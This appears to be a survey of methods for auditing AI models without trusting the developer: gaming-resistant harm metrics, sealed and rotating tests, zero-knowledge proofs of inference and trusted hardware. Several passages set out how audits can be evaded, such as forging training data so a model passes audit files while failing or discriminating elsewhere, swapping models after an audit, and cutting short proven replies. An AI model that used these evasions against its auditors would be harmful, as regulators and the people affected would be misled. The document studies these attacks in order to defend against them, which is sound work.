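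Burnat and Davidson prove that uneven visibility makes matters worse in a simple case with two similar harms, provided the less visible one matters at least as much. When the harms are less similar, it can make matters better or worse. In simulations, their method for choosing the split reduced the last measure in the table by 5–14% when all harms mattered equally and by 20–44% when they didn't. They assume that the developer can't tamper with the noise, and they don't claim that anyone audits AI this way yet. An auditor could keep the split secret so that the developer had to guess, but then nobody could tell whether the auditor had neglected a group.

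### A public metric that is harder to game

An auditor can try to design a metric that is safe to publish instead of keeping it secret. *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) does this for platforms that recommend content to children. Software gives each item a harm score between 0 and 1, and the platform passes if the average score of the items it shows is at most 0.20.

The same harmful video may score 0.95 with one caption and 0.15 with another. In a hypothetical catalogue where every harmful item has a low-scoring version, a platform could fill its whole feed with harmful material and still pass the test with an average score of 0.15.

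The repair is to publish classes of equivalent items and give every item the highest score in its class. Changing the caption then makes no difference. It also produces a guarantee. In the catalogue, every harmful class now scores at least 0.85. If H is the share of harmful items in the feed, they add at least 0.85 × H to the average, so:

0.85 × H ≤ 0.20, which gives H ≤ 0.20/0.85 = 0.235

At most 23.5% of the feed can be harmful, whatever the platform does. Under the original metric, the lowest-scoring harmful item gets 0.10, so the same calculation gives a ceiling of 0.20/0.10 = 200%, which does not limit the harmful share.

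| Score given to each item | Certified ceiling on harmful share | Harmful share if the platform maximises its own gain |
|---|---|---|
| Its own | 200% | 100% |
| Average of its class | 42.1% | 14.6% |
| Highest in its class | 23.5% | 7.4% |

The true worst case under the repaired metric is somewhat below the ceiling because harmless items also use up some of the permitted average. In this catalogue, even a platform that maximized harm could reach only 18.75%.

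Burnat and Davidson prove the guarantee on paper and then check examples by computer. For a small catalogue of six items, they tried all 53,130 ways of dividing the feed in steps of 5% and found no violation. They also used Z3 and cvc5, programs that either find a counterexample to a set of equations and inequalities or prove that none exists. The two programs gave the same answer to each of 15 questions about five catalogues. A third program, PRISM-games, checked a small three-round audit. Switching to the low-scoring version raised the worst possible harm from 10% to 100% under the original metric but left it at 10% under the repaired one.

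All the scores in these checks are invented, even in an example whose classes come from a public set of hate-speech tests. The checks therefore confirm that the mathematics works on particular catalogues, but they do not measure how often real platforms swap captions. The model also leaves out platforms that create new versions outside the published classes, lobby over how the auditor draws those classes, or fool the scoring software about a whole class. If the highest score in one harmful class is only 0.05, the ceiling rises to 400%.

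If the auditor labels one harmful item as harmless, the platform can show that item to everybody. High average agreement among labelers doesn't prevent this, because the platform can choose to show the mislabeled items. Burnat and Davidson therefore want auditors to check every item in the harmful classes, or to publish an error limit that holds for each individual item.

An insurance auditor could use the same idea by treating typed, scanned and handwritten copies of one hospital bill as a class, and counting a wrongful denial if the model denied any of them. The insurer would then gain nothing by typing up bills before an audit. The measured rate would overstate the ordinary rate of wrongful denials, which is acceptable for a claim that the rate is below 1%.

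### Sealed, rotating and random tests

Several designs keep a test secret at first and open it to inspection later. Cruz and Aji propose an olympiad for language models. The organisers publish the rules and a digital fingerprint of the encrypted tasks in advance, but keep the tasks and their types secret. Developers submit a fixed version of their model before any task is revealed, and the organisers run every model in the same way. Afterwards the organisers publish the tasks and the scoring code, and outsiders can use the fingerprint to confirm that nobody changed the tasks.

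A test that is kept secret until developers take it and then published works better than one that stays open or secret throughout. Developers can't train on the tasks beforehand, and outsiders can find mistakes in them within months. Each developer also gets only one attempt, so it can't test 27 versions and pick the best.

Cruz and Aji's proposal is weakest when developers won't hand over their models. It would let such a developer run its own model and promise not to change the version. The developer could then see the tasks as they arrive and answer with a different model, and outsiders couldn't repeat the test later without its help. Some tasks can't be made public at all, such as those that measure whether a model can help build a weapon. Each exam can also be used only once, since later models may train on it. New tasks for a general-purpose model are expensive to write, but an insurer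 receives thousands of new files every month that could serve as tasks. Using those files raises a privacy problem, because the regulator can't simply publish people's medical bills.

Rotating tests replace some or all of their items on a schedule. LiveBench, for example, draws its questions from recent information. Rotation limits memorisation but makes results harder to compare across years. If the rate of wrongful denials by an insurer's model rises from 0.5% to 0.8%, the model may have got worse or the new claim files may be harder. The auditor could repeat some old files each year to tell the difference, but the insurer is most likely to have seen those files.

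New or hidden items may also measure something slightly different from the old ones. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated a market in which AI companies compete on 13 benchmarks. Making all the benchmarks private narrowed the gap between scores and users' satisfaction on ten of them and widened it on three. On a test of clinical reasoning, the hidden items gave more weight to general reasoning, where the simulated companies were strong, and less to medical knowledge, so scores rose although users were no better served.

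Dave and colleagues built a difference between public and hidden items into the simulation, so the result can't show how common such differences are. They offer it as a hypothesis to test on real leaderboards. The result does suggest that someone other than the test's owner should inspect the hidden items.

The regulator could also publish a very large pool of files and draw the test from it at random. Suppose an insurer wrongly denies 3% of valid requests and memorises the answers to 20,000 files. If the pool contains a million files, a random test of 1,000 will include about 20 that it has memorised, and its measured rate will fall only to about 2.94%. If the pool contains only 2,000 files, the insurer can memorise them all, and its measured rate will fall to 0%.

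A large pool of test files offers no protection if the files follow a few templates, or combine a small set of building blocks as FAR.AI's attacks do, because a model can learn those patterns. Whether this counts as gaming depends on how well the pool represents real work. If a model learns to handle every layout that hospitals use, for example, it has become better at the real task.

The regulator also has to make the draw in a way that outsiders can check. Otherwise it could pick easy files for an insurer it favours, or leak the list early. One option is to base the choice on the numbers from a public lottery held after the insurers have submitted their models.

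## Proving audit results without revealing the model

An insurer may refuse to show anyone its model because a rival could copy it and a fraudster could practise on it. The auditor won't show the insurer the test files in advance. Policyholders have little reason to trust either of them, since the insurer could run a different model during the audit and the auditor could take a bribe to announce a pass. Cryptography reduces the need for trust by letting the insurer prove that one fixed, hidden model got a particular score on particular files. Anyone who has those files can check the proof.

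### Commitments

The insurer starts with a commitment, which seals the model without revealing it. A simple way to make one uses a hash function, a program that turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. The insurer adds a long random number to its model's weights and publishes the fingerprint of the two together:

Seal = Hash(weights, random number)

*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) also uses an insurer's claims model as its example. It requires a commitment to be hiding, so that the seal reveals nothing about the weights, and binding, so that the insurer can't find a second model that fits the same seal. The random number makes the commitment hiding. Without it, if the insurer sealed its approval threshold, a whole number from 0 to 100, anyone could compute all 101 fingerprints and see which matched. A long random number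 prevents this because it has too many possible values to try.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. An insurer could use one to prove that its sealed model wrongly denies four of the auditor's 1,000 valid files, and the auditor would learn nothing more about the model's weights. The insurer must always be able to prove a true statement and must have almost no chance of proving a false one.

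To build the proof, the insurer's software writes every step of the model's computation as equations and inequalities. For example, y is the ReLU of x exactly when:

y × (y − x) = 0, y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x

If x is −3, the equation allows y to be 0 or −3, and y ≥ 0 rules out −3.

A large model produces billions of such conditions. The software combines them into polynomials, seals the polynomials, and lets the verifier check them at random points. Two different polynomials of degree d or less agree at most at d points, so a random check will almost certainly expose a false one. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) draws the points from about 2^124 possible values. Random masks can hide the numbers that a check would otherwise reveal. Many systems derive the random points from a hash of the prover's messages, so the insurer can publish a single proof that anyone can check later.

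For speed, the software keeps only remainders after division by a prime number, so large totals wrap round like the hours on a clock. With the prime 7, 3 + 5 becomes 1. Solberg explains that a dishonest prover could use this to pass off a changed computation, so the proof must also show that no total grows large enough to wrap.

A full audit has four steps:

1. The insurer seals its model and publishes the seal.
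2. The auditor sends the test files and the correct decisions.
3. The insurer runs the sealed model on the files and returns the score with a proof.
4. After passing, the insurer attaches a proof to every later decision, showing that the sealed model made it.

*A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) calls the proof of a score "verifiable testing" and the proof of a single answer "verifiable inference." Verifiable inference addresses the case where a company passes its audit with a fair model and later replaces it with another. If an insurer sends a denial letter without a valid proof, the policyholder knows that the insurer hasn't shown that the audited model made the decision.

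### What the proofs cost

*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) presents ZKAUDIT, an early system for modern neural networks that covers training as well as testing. The company seals its training data and final weights, then proves that ordinary training on that data produced those weights. It must use public random numbers to order the data, so it can't choose an order that plants a hidden behaviour. Outsiders can then ask questions about the data or the model, and the company returns each answer with a proof. It can refuse questions that would reveal too much.

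The models were small, with about 3.5 million parameters in the largest image classifier and about a million in a film recommender. Proving one training step on one image took between 48 seconds and five and a half minutes, depending on the precision, and checking the proof took about 10 milliseconds. Estimating where the recommender ranked a film cost $0.42 for an answer within five percentage points and $10.59 for one within a single point. Checking 1,020 training images against a copyright holder's work cost $108. The most expensive audit, which retrained the recommender to see how its behaviour would change, cost $8,456.

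Later systems handle language models. Qu, Sun and colleagues, in *zkGPT*, were concerned that providers might secretly use smaller models to save money. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) adds that a routing service or an attacker might make the switch without the developer's knowledge. It presents FlashProve, which has the provider commit to a model and prove that each response came from it. Solberg compares FlashProve and earlier systems with Sable, his own:

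| System | Model | Reported proving speed | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Up to 13 billion parameters | Under 15 minutes per inference | Yes |
| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2 | About 22 seconds, without a graphics processor | Yes |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, with 401 billion parameters, of which each token uses 16 billion | About 111 tokens a second | Yes |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5-32B, with 32 billion parameters | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds, or 44 a second | No |

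The speeds are for different tasks. By default, a FlashProve proof checks only one token, the most likely continuation of a text of 1,024 tokens. It doesn't check replies in which the model picks words partly at random, and it accepts a reply that someone has cut short. An insurer could therefore delete the end of a denial letter, where the model explained how to appeal, and the rest would still pass. Sable's proof covers the whole reply, including where it stops.

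Proving is still much slower than running the model. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports an overhead of 70–95 times. For Sable, the overhead is 41–50 times, and proving a request of 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents. An insurer with 100,000 valid requests of that length a year could prove every decision for about $6,400, which would take one graphics processor 107 days.

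Sable would not suit this insurer, however, because its proofs leak a little information. Solberg calculates that a closed model's weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs, which the insurer would reach in ten weeks. He recommends the current version for models whose weights are already public. FlashProve hides the weights, but one seal can serve at most 688,127 batches of requests. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) describes a design that removes this limit with fresh random masks in every proof.

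Both systems also prove statements about a whole-number version of the model, because ordinary rounding can vary from one machine to another. Sable's whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B disagreed with the original about the most likely next token at 13.7% of positions in one collection of texts. Whole-number versions of two other models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of knowledge and mathematics. Because the whole-number version can differ from the original, an auditor should test the whole-number version, and the insurer should use it for real requests.

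For an audit, proving a score on a whole test set is more useful than proving single answers. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) do this for any score the auditor chooses, such as the difference between a model's average loss on two groups. Loss is higher when the model gives the correct answer less probability. They report 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters and a text of 512 tokens, but this counts only the main operations, which they measured separately.

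A difference in loss between groups doesn't measure a difference in denial rates. If a model always picks the more likely decision, and gives the correct one a probability of 51% for every older policyholder and 99% for every younger one, it makes no mistakes in either group, but its loss is much higher for older policyholders.

### Sealed hardware

A trusted execution environment is a sealed area of a processor that encrypts its contents so that even the machine's owner can't read them, and that can attest to what software it ran. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses one to hide the model from the auditor and the test from the developer. The zero-knowledge audits above don't hide the test, because the insurer has to see the test files to run them.

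The sealed area starts up with publicly known software and creates an encryption key. The chip signs a statement identifying the software that is running, using a signing key that is never supposed to leave the chip. Once the insurer and the auditor have checked the statement, they send in the encrypted model and test. The software runs the test and publishes one overall score and the fingerprints of the model and the test in a public log. When a policyholder's request arrives later, another sealed area loads the model only if its fingerprint matches the one in the log, then signs the decision.

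Schnabl and colleagues tried this on Amazon's cloud with a compressed version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. On a general knowledge test, the compressed model scored 51.4%, while the uncompressed model scored 58.9% on a graphics processor.

| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost of 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed area on an ordinary processor | 1.84 | $5.80 |
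| Same number of processor cores, not sealed | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| Graphics processor, not sealed | 202 | $0.12 |

Sealing roughly doubled the cost, mainly because it required a larger machine. Most of the slowdown came from running without a graphics processor. Some graphics processors now offer sealed areas too, and Schnabl and colleagues expect these to bring the overhead down to about five times. At the time, a sealed area could not span several graphics processors, which limited model size.

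This protection depends on the hardware and its maker, and researchers have repeatedly broken such hardware, including through physical tampering. Schnabl and colleagues cite attacks that read secrets from side effects of a computation and others that interfere with the memory. An insurer that runs the audit on its own premises has unlimited time to tamper with the machine.

A break can let an attacker read the sealed memory, so the model and the test are no longer secret. The damage is worse if the attacker obtains the signing key, because they can then sign any score for any model, and outsiders can't tell a forged statement from a real one. Makers can withdraw approval from vulnerable versions once someone reports the weakness, but nobody may know how long an attacker had been using it, which casts doubt on results already in the log.

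Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on hardware from several makers. This makes scores harder to forge, but it also gives attackers more chances to steal the model and the test. Suppose each of three makers' hardware has an independent 10% chance of being broken. If a reader accepts only a score that all three confirm, the chance that an attacker could forge it is 0.1%. The chance that at least one machine leaks the model and the test is about 27%.

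### Forging the training data

A zero-knowledge proof of a model's score can be valid even when the score is misleading. Luck and colleagues show how a developer can arrange this if it sees the audit files before sealing its model. The developer forges the training data so that honest training produces a model that does well on the audit files and badly on others. It doesn't tamper with the proof or the training procedure.

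Suppose the insurer wants to deny as many requests as possible and uses a decision tree, a model that sorts files with a series of yes-or-no questions. It knows that the auditor will test a valid bill for €1,000 and three nights in hospital. It teaches the tree to approve that bill and surrounds it with forged neighbours:

| Training file | Amount | Nights | Decision taught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit file | €1,000 | 3 | Approve |
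| Forged | €999.50 | 3 | Deny |
| Forged | €1,000.50 | 3 | Deny |
| Forged | €1,000 | 2.5 | Deny |
| Forged | €1,000 | 3.5 | Deny |

The insurer does the same for every audit file. Luck and colleagues prove that a standard training method, run until every branch of the tree ends in a single decision, then gives:

The tree approves a file only if every entry is within ε of the same entry in some audit file

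Here ε is the distance to the forged neighbours, which is 0.5 in the example. The tree gets every audit file right but denies a genuine bill for €1,040. Each audit file needs two forged neighbours per entry, so an audit of 1,000 files with 20 entries each needs 40,000 forgeries, which a computer can generate in moments.

Luck and colleagues tested variants of the attack on six public datasets, including loan and criminal justice records, mostly with 1,000 audit records. With one variant, the model was over 99% accurate on the audit set and under 30% accurate on fresh records from the same source. Its accuracy on fresh records was below chance because this variant was designed to make the model wrong as often as possible. Policyholders would soon notice such a model, so a real insurer would probably choose a milder version, which the method also allows. The attack still worked when the developer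 knew only a small part of the audit set.

A similar trick defeats fairness audits. The developer trains the model to decide at random on the audit files and by sex on all others. On three datasets, the gap between men and women was close to zero in the audit and close to 100 percentage points on the other files.

Proof that the developer trained the model honestly doesn't help against this attack, because the training was honest. Comparing the training data with the audit data doesn't help either, because the developer can add more copies of the audit files until the averages match. Luck and colleagues prove that this always defeats one common statistical test. Their proofs about the attack itself cover decision trees, and they describe their results for neural networks as preliminary. Large networks can also memorise audited answers, so there is little reason to expect them to be safe from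 it.

The attack on differential privacy doesn't require knowledge of a test. Private training adds enough noise to hide the influence of any one record. If the developer puts 50 copies of a person's record into the data, the noise is too weak to hide their combined influence, but the developer can prove that it followed the private training procedure.

Luck and colleagues then examined nine published certification schemes. Three were vulnerable to the attack. Another three didn't specify clearly enough when the developer sees the test, but their designers suggested using public datasets, which would make them vulnerable too. The remaining three resisted the attack: one checks fairness separately for each customer, another can fall back on customers' real requests, and the third makes the developer seal its model before it sees the test. The third scheme also requires a deposit from both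 sides, and the developer loses its deposit if it can't prove the accuracy it promised.

One of the three vulnerable schemes includes no cryptographic proof that the reported decisions came from the model, so a developer could alter them. In the other five weaker schemes, the cryptography works as designed, but it proves a statement about particular data, such as the score on the audit files. That statement can be true even if the model does badly on other files.

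### Sealing first and testing afterwards

To fix this, the developer first seals its model, the auditor then draws fresh files at random, and the developer proves its score on those files. Because the files don't depend on the model, the statistics of random samples apply again, even if the developer forged its training data.

For accuracy, Luck and colleagues set a target error rate t and a margin δ. The model passes if its measured error rate is at most t + δ. The guarantee is then:

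True error rate ≤ t + 2δ, except with probability at most 2e^(−2nδ²)

Here n is the number of fresh files. The chance of a wrong verdict is below 0.1% with 10,000 files and a margin of two percentage points, or with 40,000 files and a margin of one.

This is too loose for the insurer's claim. With a target of 1% and 40,000 files, a pass would guarantee only that the error rate is at most 3%. The formula is loose because it has to work for any error rate, and rare errors vary less from sample to sample than common ones. The auditor can keep the same order of events but use the exact Clopper–Pearson limit instead. Under that limit, four wrongful denials in 1,000 fresh valid files would still support the claim. To match the 0.1% standard, 688 files with no wrongful denials would be enough, but a model with a true error rate of 0.5% would pass that test only about 3% of the time.

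The auditor can't reuse the same files next year, because the insurer has seen them and can forge its next training set around them. Mixing old and new files doesn't solve the problem, because the old files lower the measured error rate. Suppose a model wrongly denies 3% of new files and none of the old ones. If half the test files are old, the measured rate is 1.5%. If three quarters are old, it falls to 0.75%, which seems to support the insurer's claim.

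The auditor can collect new files for every audit, keep the test inside sealed hardware, or check a sample of real decisions throughout the year. The two sides can also use secure multiparty computation to compute the score together without showing each other their data. This keeps the test hidden without trusted hardware, but it takes a lot of computation.

Sealing doesn't stop the insurer from having many versions tested and announcing only the best result, but a public register of every seal and score would let outsiders count the attempts.

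The repair also assumes that the auditor doesn't leak the files early or choose easy ones. An auditor could reduce the need for trust by sealing the pool of files before the insurer seals its model, and then using public random numbers to draw the test. Privacy training needs a different repair, because the developer supplies the data. Luck and colleagues suggest that people sign their own records, which would expose duplicates, but they haven't found an efficient way to do it.

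### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof establishes only the statement as written, so it can't correct a specification that leaves out unanswered requests. It also doesn't test whether the decisions used to score the model are correct. If the adjusters who made those decisions share the model's mistakes, the insurer can prove an excellent score despite them.

A proof also cannot make the test representative. Luck and colleagues assume that the auditor can sample from the requests the model will receive in use. But an auditor of insurance claims usually depends on the insurer to supply the files, and even a random sample of the records misses any handwritten requests that clerks never recorded. The insurer's post room could publish a daily seal of everything it receives so that policyholders could check that their own requests are included, but this would expose missing files only if enough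 people checked.

Proofs of later decisions also depend on the input. The insurer can prove that its sealed model denied a file even if someone removed a page before the model read it. To rule this out, policyholders need to see the exact input and compare it with what they sent. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues make a similar point about social media, where an auditor must also confirm that the company gave its model genuine, correctly prepared data.

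A valid proof also doesn't show what people do with the model's decision. Staff may overrule approvals, or the payment system may lose them. An auditor would need payment records and staff interviews to find out. For frontier models, Anthropic suggests that proofs of inference could help check whether companies comply with rules on the pace of AI development. Such a proof can establish which model produced a response, but not whether that model is safe.
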